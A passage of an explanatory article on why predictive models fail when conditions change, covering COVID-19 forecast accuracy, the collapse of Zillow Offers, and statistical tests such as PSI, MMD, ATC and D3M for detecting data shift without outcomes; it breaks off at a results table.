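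Case forecasts did much worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them. According to its abstract, most case forecasts outperformed a naive baseline, but in its detailed results only 7 of 22 teams' models did so for states, and 11 for the country as a whole. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* likewise found that about two-thirds of case models failed to beat a forecast of no change. It found no advantage for ensembles, whereas Lopez and colleagues found that the Hub's ensemble matched or beat the baseline in every state. The difference may come from scoring, because the *Accuracy* study used only percentage errors, which don't measure how well a forecast expresses its uncertainty.

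The most accurate case model was an ensemble called LNQ-ens1, but its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021. Its record therefore leaves out the Delta and Omicron waves, two of the hardest periods to forecast.

### Turning points

Forecasts were least reliable when cases were changing fastest. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the true numbers fell inside the 95% intervals. The CDC's checks had shown this problem by November 2020, even in the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts. The agency kept posting case forecasts until December 2021. In the last set, the true numbers fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon from one to four weeks ahead.

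Small changes in behaviour have large effects because infections multiply. If cases grow by 30% a week, after four weeks they reach 1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9 times their starting level. If people become cautious and cases shrink by 20% a week instead, the number of cases falls to 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.4 times that level. The two outcomes differ by a factor of seven, but both are compatible with the data up to today, which don't show when people will start to avoid each other or a government will close schools. Only 3 of the 26 case models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed that behaviour would change during the forecast period. Forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks when cases were peaking.

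This also explains why frequent refitting worked better for electricity than for cases. French load dropped to a new level and then changed fairly slowly, so yesterday's error was a good guide to today's. In an epidemic, the growth rate keeps changing, so a model refitted while cases are rising will predict a further rise at the peak, when cases are about to fall. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, identify policy changes as a further source of error.

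Deaths were easier to forecast because they follow cases by some weeks, so a rise in cases gave advance notice. Even so, Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. They also warned against judging forecasters only on turning points, because that would reward anyone who constantly predicts dramatic changes.

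Some turning points were predictable. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* describes two models that predicted a downturn in Polish cases in early 2021. Both simulated individuals and relied heavily on the effects of earlier restrictions in Poland. Modellers had no such experience to use in March 2020, when Poland was only beginning to impose restrictions.

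### The dispute over whether forecasting failed

In June 2020, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued that COVID-19 forecasting had largely failed and that governments had done serious harm by trusting it. New York's governor had been told to expect to need up to 140,000 hospital beds, but on 10 April the state had 18,569 COVID-19 patients in hospital. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, but 896 people died. Ioannidis and his colleagues blamed causes including poor early data and the assumption that everyone mixes equally.

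Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, replied that both the forecasters and their critics were wrong to focus on single numbers. Their argument rests on the distribution of deaths in past pandemics, for which the probability of at least x deaths falls roughly as

P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−α)

If pandemic deaths follow a power law with exponent α = 1, a pandemic ten times as deadly is one-tenth as likely. Cirillo and Taleb had earlier studied 72 pandemics and estimated that α was below 1, which means that the rarest and largest events dominate the average and the sample average never converges, however much data is collected. Governments should then prepare for the extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes, rather than wait for a better estimate of expected deaths.

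Ioannidis and colleagues objected that the 72 pandemics were the most famous ones, so the sample was biased towards disasters. Taleb and colleagues answered that the method is meant for studying extremes, and that α stayed about the same in random subsets of the list. That test can't be used to detect outbreaks missing from the whole list, but missing small ones would matter little because α describes how the largest ones are distributed. A stronger point in favor of Ioannidis and colleagues is that a long-run distribution gives little guidance on how many beds Tennessee needs next week. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted extreme precautions at the start of an outbreak but wanted governments to revise them as evidence about the particular virus came in.

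Taleb and colleagues also argued that accuracy is the wrong test for a forecast that leads people to act. If a warning of mass deaths persuades people to stay at home, the deaths do not happen and the forecast appears wrong. *MATHEMATICAL MODELS FOR COVID-19 PANDEMIC* similarly defends the early models, whose highest death projections assumed no intervention.

This defence works for only some of the failures. The New York projection assumed that infections would keep doubling nearly every three days, and distancing slowed them. In Tennessee, one model's estimate of the hospital beds needed fell from 15,500 to 1,232 within a few days in early April. Behaviour cannot have changed enough in that time to explain a twelvefold revision, so the first estimate was bad. The Georgia forecast explicitly predicted what would follow reopening, and Georgia did reopen, although people may have remained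 more careful than the model assumed.

In *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman took a position between the two sides. He agreed that single-number forecasts are close to useless and that forecasting a whole distribution is very hard. But he thought it unfair to treat the flaws of one much-publicised University of Washington model as typical of the field. He also pointed out that Ioannidis had himself estimated in April that the United States would have fewer than 40,000 deaths that season, which was far too low.

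The Hub's later results partly support both positions. Its teams had to give ranges, so the objection to single numbers does not apply to them. The Hub also asked for forecasts that allowed for any change in policy or behaviour, so it is fair to score them against what happened, even if many teams assumed that current conditions would continue. By that measure, short-term forecasts of deaths were useful, but most case forecasts were worse than assuming case numbers would stay the same.

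## Zillow Offers: home-price forecasts used to buy homes

In 2021 Zillow, an American property website, bought thousands of homes based on forecasts of their prices a few months later. Like the forecasts of COVID-19 cases, these failed when a trend changed, and Zillow wrote off $304 million in one quarter. The Real Deal (2021) reported that estate agents and rival buyers blamed a faulty algorithm. Zillow's best-known model had a fairly good record at valuing homes, but that record did not cover the predictions needed to buy and resell them.

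### What the Zestimate's record covered

The Zestimate, which Zillow launched in 2006, estimates what a home would sell for today. It uses tax and property records, photographs and details that owners supply, and Zillow publishes it for more than 100 million homes. In *Zillow’s home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*, Metz reports that its median error in November 2021 was 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for homes off it. This means that half of the estimates for listed homes came within 1.9% of the sale price. Zillow Group's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives higher median errors, 2.65% and 7.26%.

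The lower figure is for listed homes, whose prices are easier to estimate. Zillow's *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm* explains that for these homes, the Zestimate uses the asking price and the number of days on the market. The asking price already reflects the judgment of people who have seen the home. Zillow told Fortune (2022) that most of the homes it bought were not yet listed, so the error of about 7% is more relevant. On a $350,000 home, that is nearly $25,000, and half of the errors were larger.

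Zillow Offers, which began in April 2018, was an "iBuyer", a business that uses algorithms to buy homes directly from their owners and resell them quickly. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), describes how Zillow set its offers. A pricing expert first adjusted the Zestimate, and then other models predicted how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. Zillow also inspected the home and estimated the cost of repairs before making a final offer. From February 2021, it used the unadjusted Zestimate as its initial cash offer in some cities.

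The business therefore depended on the resale price three to six months ahead, after repairs and other costs. A Zillow spokesperson told Metz that the company had used the Zestimate only as "a starting point" and that the difficulty was forecasting future prices. This is a reasonable defence of the Zestimate, but it also means that the published error rates were not evidence that Zillow Offers would work. Zillow did test its forecasts. On the November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had relied on historical data and countless simulations (Zillow Group, 2021). Those data came from before the pandemic, and he said that later price movements were larger than the models had treated as possible.

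### Expansion and closure

Barton wanted Zillow Offers to buy and sell 5,000 homes a month by 2024. From April 2018 to September 2021, it bought about 27,000 homes and sold nearly 17,000. Much of that difference came from the last three months, when it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. Its inventory rose from 3,142 homes to 9,790 in those months, according to GeekWire.

On 18 October 2021 Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It attributed the $304 million write-down to having bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had already agreed to buy.

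### Adverse selection

An unbiased model can still lead a buyer to overpay on average. Suppose Zillow offers exactly what it thinks each home is worth, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 5%. Owners know more than the model does, for example about a crack in the foundations, and they can ask a local agent for a second opinion. If they accept only offers above the true value, Zillow buys only the homes it has overvalued. Its average overpayment is then

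E[error | error > 0] = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

With σ at 5%, the average overpayment is about 4%, or $14,000 on a $350,000 home. A median error of 7%, like the Zestimate's for unlisted homes, would correspond to a σ of about 10% and an average overpayment of about 8%. Inspections and adjustments by staff presumably made the final offers more accurate than that.

In practice, many owners will accept a little less than their home is worth for a quick, certain sale. Suppose they accept anything above 95% of the true value, and Zillow offers 5% less than its estimate. Owners still accept only when the estimate is too high, so the average overestimate of 4% cuts Zillow's average gain from the intended 5% to about 1%.

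Historical accuracy tests do not show this effect because the owners in them were not deciding whether to sell at the model's price, so the tests include homes whether the model valued them too high or too low. Once Zillow makes real offers, owners reject most of the low ones, so which homes it buys depends on the model's errors. A larger test set would not reveal the effect, but a more accurate model would reduce it.

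Zillow could have checked for adverse selection by comparing its estimates with the resale prices of homes it had bought, after adjusting for repairs and market changes. By September 2021 it had nearly 17,000 completed sales to use. Barton said only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had accepted one, so the homes Zillow bought were a small, self-selected group. This does not prove that Zillow bought mainly overvalued homes, since many of its offers may have been low.

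### Rising prices and early profits

A rising market can hide overpayment. As a share of a home's value, the profit is roughly

margin ≈ fee + price growth while held − overpayment − costs

Zillow economist Tucker (2021) told Congress in *J. Tucker Testimony* that annual growth in American home values rose from less than 4% in February 2020 to more than 13% in May 2021. In the first nine months of 2021, Zillow sold homes after owning them for an average of 72 days. Over that time, growth of 4% a year adds 0.8% to a home's value, and growth of 13% adds 2.4%. If the forecast assumed the slower rate, homes would tend to sell for more than predicted, and the company would seem good at choosing them.

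The table shows averages per home sold, from Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021). The middle column is the nine-month total minus the third quarter.

| | July–Sept 2020 | Jan–June 2021 | July–Sept 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold | 583 | 4,051 | 3,032 |
| Resale price | $318,875 | $363,615 | $386,772 |
| Purchase cost | $290,369 | $316,659 | $354,482 |
| Renovation | $13,772 | $10,290 | $7,369 |
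| Holding, selling and interest | $22,240 | $18,001 | $17,840 |
| Return | −$7,506 | $18,665 | $7,081 |

The return improved by about $26,000 per home between the first two columns. Lower costs accounted for roughly 30% of that, and the rest came from a wider gap between purchase and resale prices. Chief financial officer Allen Parker later said that the company's forecasts had not kept up with rising prices in the first half of 2021. A large part of the profit therefore came from a forecasting error in Zillow's favour.

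Zillow aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on each home. In the second quarter of 2021 its margin was 5.76%, nearly three times the upper limit. But people are less likely to question a profit than a loss of the same size. According to the investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022), Zillow told shareholders in August that record purchases reflected stronger pricing models, and several analysts repeated the point.

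The third-quarter results for sold homes alone were also misleading. Zillow made an average of $7,081 on each home it sold that quarter, but wrote down its unsold homes by an average of about $31,000 each. It had held the sold homes for an average of 74 days, so it had bought many of them in the spring. Homes it had overpriced were also likely to sell more slowly, which would leave them out of the average for sold homes.

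### Four explanations for the losses

Barton's main explanation was that prices had become too hard to forecast. He expected the margin to fall from 5.76% in the second quarter to between −5% and −7% in the fourth. Yet American home-price indices were still rising, as an analyst on the call pointed out. Parker agreed that the market was strong but said that growth had slowed sharply.

A rough calculation shows how much of the swing in margin this could explain. Suppose Zillow's models assumed annual growth of 4% in spring, when the true rate was 13%, and then 13% in summer, just as growth stopped. Over a 72-day holding period, the first error would add 1.7 points to the margin and the second would subtract 2.4, a total change of about 4 points. Over six months, the change would be about 11 points. Forecasting errors alone can therefore explain the full swing only if homes took much longer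 than usual to sell, or if prices in Zillow's cities had been rising much faster than the national average.

The investors suing Zillow offer another explanation. They allege that the company was missing its purchase targets and deliberately bid more than its models recommended, under a programme called Project Ketchup, to catch up with its competitors. They say it added an average of 4 to 8 percentage points to its offers between about June and August 2021. The court's later order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), describes increases of up to 7%. Zillow bought an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the programme and 7,359 a quarter in the three quarters after it began.

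In the simple model of adverse selection above, adding 6 points to every offer would raise the share of owners who accept from 50% to 88%, and the average overpayment from 4% to about 7%. That increase in overpayment would account for a good part of the swing that slower price growth does not explain.

These allegations are still unproven, and the court had to accept them as true at that stage of the case. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial will begin in September 2027. Zillow argues that these adjustments do not really differ from changes to its pricing models, and that it was responding to demand in a competitive market. The two explanations are compatible. The former employees whom the investors cite said that Zillow had been underestimating price growth, which matches Parker's account. Raising offers by hand could have been a sensible correction in May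 but an expensive mistake by August. If the allegations are correct, though, Zillow did not pay the prices its models recommended, so some of the losses are evidence about management decisions rather than the models.

Analysts' checks of Zillow's listings confirm that it had paid too much, but they do not show why. KeyBanc examined 650 of its homes and found 66% listed for less than Zillow had paid, at an average discount of 4.5%. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) reports a Bank of America review of more than 300 homes. Zillow had first listed these at an average of 5% above cost, then often had to cut the price. At the latest asking prices, it would lose 2% on average, and in Austin those prices were 7% below cost.

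Zillow did have a shortage of renovation workers, but this explains the October pause better than it explains the losses. According to the complaint, Business Insider reported that holding a home cost Zillow about $225 a day. Zillow's figures for homes sold in the third quarter imply only about $61 a day in holding costs and interest, perhaps because they leave out overheads. Even at the higher figure, an extra month would cost $6,750 per home, far less than the average write-down of $31,000. The homes Zillow held at the end of September had been in inventory for an average of only 44 days. Delays did, however, expose Zillow to price changes for longer. The investors allege that Zillow partly caused the shortage by paying contractors too little, and its renovation spending per home had fallen by almost half in a year.

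The last explanation, thin margins and heavy capital needs, is about why Zillow closed the business instead of trying to fix it. Barton said the company could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But he thought Zillow Offers would need to be 10 or 20 times larger to be consistently profitable, and that a bad forecast at that size could endanger the whole company.

Buying more homes does not remove this risk. Let σₘ be the typical error in forecasting the market as a whole and σₕ the typical error for an individual home. If the individual errors are independent and average out to zero, the typical error for n homes together is

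√(σₘ² + σₕ²/n)

With 9,790 homes, a σₕ of 7% contributes less than 0.1%, while a 3% error in the market forecast remains 3%. Zillow held $3.76 billion of homes in September 2021, so a 3% error would be about $113 million. The Zestimate's published error rates mostly measure errors on individual homes. Data on the market-wide error are scarce because house prices go through few booms and busts. Nikhil Malik, who has studied the Zestimate at the University of Southern California, made a similar point to Metz.

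Zillow's forecasts after the closure were also wrong, this time too pessimistic. Zillow had expected its homes division to lose about $348 million in the fourth quarter, before interest, tax and some other costs, but the actual loss was $206 million, according to Zillow Group. The company said it was selling homes faster than it had anticipated and at better prices, RISMedia reported. This supports Barton's claim that Zillow could not forecast prices well enough, but suggests the homes were less overpriced than the company had feared in November.

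### Opendoor and Offerpad

Opendoor and Offerpad had started buying homes a few years before Zillow, and they also used algorithms to price them. Neither announced a pause when Zillow closed its home-buying business. An Opendoor spokesperson told GeekWire that the company was "open for business" and had strong results per home. Algorithmic pricing alone therefore cannot explain why Zillow left.

Conditions had become harder for all iBuyers. They bought 27,244 homes in the third quarter of 2021, and Zillow bought more than a third of these. The median markup on homes they resold fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, according to a summary of Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. The markup figures include Zillow's own sales, so they do not show how much better its rivals did.

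Opendoor and Offerpad kept buying homes after Zillow stopped, but this does not prove that their forecasts were better. Zillow could fall back on its advertising business, which made $130 million before tax that quarter, while Opendoor and Offerpad existed mainly to buy and sell homes. Both were hurt when mortgage rates rose steeply in 2022. Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion that year, Offerpad also made a loss, and Redfin, a property company with a smaller home-buying service, closed that service in November. Opendoor and Offerpad were still trading in mid-2025, when OnlineEd's *iBuyers Don’t Work* (2025) argued that it was hard to see iBuyers becoming profitable in the near term. That is a blogger's opinion, but the losses of 2022 are good evidence that the difficulty was not confined to Zillow.

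### Who could see the problem before the closure

Economists had described the general risk almost a year earlier. In December 2020, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues published *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult*, a study of iBuyers using data from 2013 to 2018. According to Stanford GSB, they identified a trade-off between making offers quickly and predicting a home's value accurately. The paper was publicly available, but Zillow could not have used it to predict when losses would arrive.

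Zillow's managers had the best evidence, because they could compare each purchase price with the model's recommendation and with the eventual sale price. The company's own market data also showed the trend changing. Zillow (2021) reported in November that median list prices had been falling since July and that the share of listings with a price cut had nearly doubled since April. That report came out after the closure, but Zillow had been collecting the data throughout the summer. A former employee says that when someone asked Barton about the renovation backlog at a company meeting in July or August, he mentioned slowing or stopping purchases.

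Investors had less information. The unusually high second-quarter margin was public in August, but most analysts took it as good news. The data company YipitData says it told clients in early September to expect a large shortfall in Zillow Offers' revenue, but this claim comes from YipitData's own advertising, and a revenue shortfall is not the same as overpaying for homes. The first clear public warning in the investors' complaint came on 4 October, when RBC Capital Markets said its analysis of listings around Phoenix suggested Zillow had overpaid for many homes.

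Zillow's own forecast contained no such warning. *Where Zillow says home prices are headed in 2022* (Lambert, 2021) reported that, a week after the RBC report, Zillow's model predicted a 11.7% rise in American home prices over the next 12 months. The Zestimate's published error rates did not show the problem either. In June 2021, as Zillow was speeding up its purchases, Inman (2021) reported that an update had reduced the median error for unlisted homes by one percentage point, to 6.9%.

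## Detecting changed inputs before outcomes are known

Zillow needed months to learn what a home would resell for, and a bank usually waits longer to learn whether a borrower will repay. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. The bank must wait a year to check whether about five of them defaulted. But it has their incomes and existing debts from the first day, so it can compare these with the data used to build the model and treat a large difference as a warning.

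### Comparing two samples of inputs

Such a comparison needs a sample of old inputs, usually from the data used to build or validate the model, and a sample of new ones. Two samples differ a little even when they come from the same distribution, so a statistical test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Analysts often raise an alarm when this probability, called the p-value, is below 5%.

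For a single numerical input such as age, they can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. With F(z) as the share of a sample at or below the value z, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 40% of the old patients and 55% of the new ones are 50 or younger, and this is the largest gap at any age, so D is 0.15. With 200 patients in each sample, chance produces a gap above about 0.136 only 5% of the time, so the test detects a change. With 100 in each, the limit is about 0.19, so the test does not detect one.

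A model with 20 inputs needs 20 such tests. At a 5% threshold, they would produce an average of one false alarm per run. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here.

Testing inputs one at a time can also miss changes in how they combine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are elderly and half take a blood thinner. At first these are the same people, but later the drug is equally common at all ages. Both shares are still 50%, yet the model must now make predictions for young patients on the drug, a group absent from its training data. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, warn that routine data checks in health care look at one variable at a time and so miss such changes.

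Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs together. It uses a measure of similarity between two cases, such as κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average κ(old, old) + average κ(new, new) − 2 × average κ(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, an old case resembles the new cases about as much as it resembles other old ones, and the result is close to zero. To find the p-value, analysts shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and count how often the shuffled data give a result at least as large. The method compares every pair of cases, so it is slow for large samples, and it becomes less sensitive as the number of variables grows.

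Another option is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, using half of the cases from each group, and test it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. On 200 held-out cases, 115 correct answers would be enough to raise an alarm. Recht and colleagues used such a classifier on their re-collected CIFAR-10 images, and Zech and colleagues used a similar one to identify hospitals from X-rays. The cases the classifier most confidently labels as new also help people see what has changed.

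### The population stability index

Banks most often use the population stability index (PSI). They divide borrowers into bins, for example by credit score, and compare the share e in each bin when they built the model with the actual share a now:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose four bins each held 25% of borrowers and now hold 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The four terms are 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.071, so the PSI is about 0.23. By the usual rule, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean rebuilding the model, so this bank should investigate. The index does not show whether borrowers have become safer or riskier. If the bins run from the lowest scores to the highest, they have become safer, but shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would also give 0.23.

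The PSI thresholds have little justification. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not relate them to sample size. When nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly (B − 1)/n for B bins and n borrowers. With 10 bins and 50 borrowers, that is 0.18, which is high enough to require investigation. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated this case, with no change in the borrowers, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples. Some bank portfolios contain fewer than 100 borrowers.

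They also simulated a real shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. Only 0.03% of samples of 500 borrowers had a PSI of at least 0.25. The researchers count this as a failure to detect the shift, but under Lewis's rule a PSI of 0.1 warrants only investigation. Their objection is really that the 0.25 threshold is too lenient for large samples.

When PSI is near a threshold, whether it crosses depends partly on chance. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), one variable had an average PSI above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated samples fell below that threshold. Two banks facing the same change could therefore reach different decisions about rebuilding their scorecards. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, criticises using these benchmarks without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss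 real shifts. PSI also becomes infinite if a bin becomes empty.

Potgieter and colleagues propose that a bank should instead decide how much change it can tolerate in any bin, such as 5 percentage points, and raise an alarm only when the data would be unlikely if every change were within that limit. This method accounts for sample size, but the bank still has to choose the limit.

### Tests on simulated image shifts

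Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting shifts in two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits). They added noise to images, rotated and zoomed them, removed images of one class, or made tiny alterations designed to fool a classifier. They changed 10%, 50% or all of the images and drew samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

An image contains hundreds or thousands of pixel values, so most of the methods first reduced it to a few numbers. One used an untrained autoencoder, a network designed to compress images. Another used the image classifier's probabilities for the ten classes. The table shows the share of shifts that some of the methods detected at a 5% threshold.

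| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS tests on the model's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the model's outputs | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Classifier for old and new images | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

KS tests on the model's own outputs did best overall. One likely reason is that the model has only ten outputs to test. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each pixel to about 0.006%, compared with 0.5% for each output. The outputs also keep the differences that matter for distinguishing the classes and discard much of the rest. Earlier theory had justified the method only for prevalence shift, which must change the mix of predictions unless the model confuses the classes so badly that different class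 mixes produce the same mix of predictions. Rabanser and colleagues found that the method also worked for many other shifts.

A model's outputs are convenient to monitor because anyone running the model already has them. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) suggest in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* that hospitals without outcome data monitor how often a model predicts each class and how confident it is.

Small shifts were much harder to detect. When the researchers removed some of the images of one class, the best method detected the shift in 7% of trials with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. When they altered only a tenth of the images, it detected 25% of shifts with 100 images and 54% with 1,000. A hospital with a few unusual patients a week could therefore wait a long time for an alarm.

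### Changed meaning without changed inputs

However large the sample, no test on inputs alone can detect a pure concept shift, one that leaves P(x) unchanged. Consider two possible worlds in which a model might be working:

World A: P(fever) = 0.5, P(infection | fever) = 0.8, P(infection | no fever) = 0.1

World B: P(fever) = 0.5, P(infection | fever) = 0.2, P(infection | no fever) = 0.1

Any sample of patients' temperatures is equally likely in worlds A and B, so a test that uses only temperatures raises an alarm equally often in both. If the model was built in world A and the test has a 5% false alarm rate there, it also has a 5% chance of detecting a move to world B. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives a similar example, in which the old and new data differ only in their labels and no amount of unlabelled data helps.

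The failure can be severe. The table compares world B with a milder change, in which more patients have a fever but a fever is as likely to indicate an infection as before. The model predicts an infection whenever a patient has a fever.

| | World A | More fever | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with fever | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Infection rate among them | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| PSI compared with world A | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
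| Model's accuracy | 85% | 83% | 55% |

With 200 patients, any of the tests above would almost certainly detect the rise in fever, which lowers the model's accuracy by two points. In world B, accuracy falls by 30 points, but testing the inputs would not reveal the loss.

Many concept shifts also change the inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as high risk. A new lender then checks the whole population for marketing. Everyone gains an enquiry and appears riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. A test on the number of enquiries would raise an alarm, but an influx of riskier applicants could raise the same alarm. To tell which had happened, the bank would have to find out where the enquiries came from.

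In spring 2009, Google Flu Trends missed an epidemic because search volume was too low, so a test on that volume would probably have found nothing unusual. In April 2020, unemployment would have set off any test on the inputs to a loan-loss model. But the test would not have shown that relief was keeping defaults down, and a bank might have taken the alarm as confirmation that heavy losses were coming.

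Dolin and colleagues recommend separate tests for changed data and for worse performance. Their tests for concept shift and performance need outcomes. They add that the test for covariate shift assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes has not changed, which users usually cannot verify.

### Alarms about harmless changes

With enough data, tests also flag differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are now 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15% and correctly rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, but the result is of no practical use. Some banks rescore millions of customers every month, which makes even smaller changes detectable, because random variation in such a share shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 100 times as many customers, a bank can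 detect a change a tenth as large.

One remedy is to measure the size of the change instead of the strength of the evidence for it. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest an effect size for each category,

γ = |a − e| / √(e(1 − e))

which does not depend on the number of customers. Here it is 0.01, far below the 0.1 that they suggest as a threshold for the weighted average over all categories.

A large change in the inputs can be harmless too. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their tests detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate as before. They also found a harmless shift between MNIST's training and test images, which researchers had assumed came from a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, and the p-value for the difference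 was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The classifier that tells old cases from new can also be used to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The method is to take the cases it most confidently labels as new, look up the correct answers, and check whether the original model got them right. In experiments on images, this worked with correct answers for only 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 of the images. It still requires some outcomes, which a radiologist might supply within a day but a lender could not.

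### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some researchers try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data directly from unlabelled examples. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can do this for every model and every kind of shift. Estimating accuracy this way requires assumptions that, together with the old data and the new inputs, determine P(y|x) in the new data.

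In the fever example, suppose a hospital sees the share of patients with fever rise from 50% to 70% and has no outcomes yet. If this is covariate shift, 80% of patients with fever still have an infection, and the model's accuracy has fallen from 85% to 83%. If it is prevalence shift, infected patients are as likely to have a fever as before, but the share of patients who are infected has risen from 45% to about 73%, and the model's accuracy has risen to 87%. The temperatures are the same in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell from them whether accuracy has risen or fallen unless it assumes which kind of shift occurred.

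Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses a model's confidence in its answers to estimate its error rate on new cases. Suppose the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 old cases with known outcomes. ATC finds the confidence level that exactly 100 of the 1,000 old cases fall below, say 0.7. If 180 of 1,000 new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%.

The table compares ATC with three simpler methods by the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The first method uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. The second starts from the old accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence. The third trains two copies of the model from different random starting points and uses the rate at which they disagree as the estimated error rate.

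| New data | Average confidence | Fall in confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Objects of unfamiliar subtypes | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

An error of 0.8 points on ImageNet is impressive, given that models lose more than 10 points on the re-collected images. In the test in the last row, the classes stayed the same but the new images showed subtypes missing from the training data. ATC was off by 18 points on this test, and the other methods by nearly 30. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy on unfamiliar subtypes, where users most need an estimate.

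ATC works if the share of predictions below its confidence threshold matches the error rate on new data, as it did on old data. No one can check this without outcomes. In world B, the model would be exactly as confident as in world A, so ATC would still estimate its accuracy at 85% when the true figure is 55%.

Other estimators make different assumptions. According to *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), one assumes covariate shift and requires users to specify roughly which features have shifted, while another assumes that users know the new prevalence. The paper's method allows prevalence and a few features to change together, but not all features at once.

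### D3M: alarms based on disagreement

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method meant to raise an alarm only when a model has become less accurate. It relies on the fact that many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. These models agree on cases where the training data contain enough information to determine the prediction. If they start to disagree on new cases, the training data probably contain too little information about such cases, and the deployed model may be wrong about them.

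D3M works in three stages:

1. Developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over its outputs instead of fixed values. They can then draw many alternative sets of predictions from one network.
2. They take a small batch of held-out old cases, draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's main predictions. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
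3. In use, they calculate the same maximum for each batch of new cases and raise an alarm if it exceeds, for example, 90% of the values from the old batches.

The last stage needs neither outcomes nor the training data, which helps hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every device.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where models were already known to lose accuracy: heart disease records from new hospitals, re-collected CIFAR-10 images, and Camelyon17 tissue images. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm on batches of 50 new cases, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. Detectron is an earlier method that also uses disagreement but needs the training data and further training during use.

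| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on the model's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Classifier for old and new cases | 98% | 4% | 59% |
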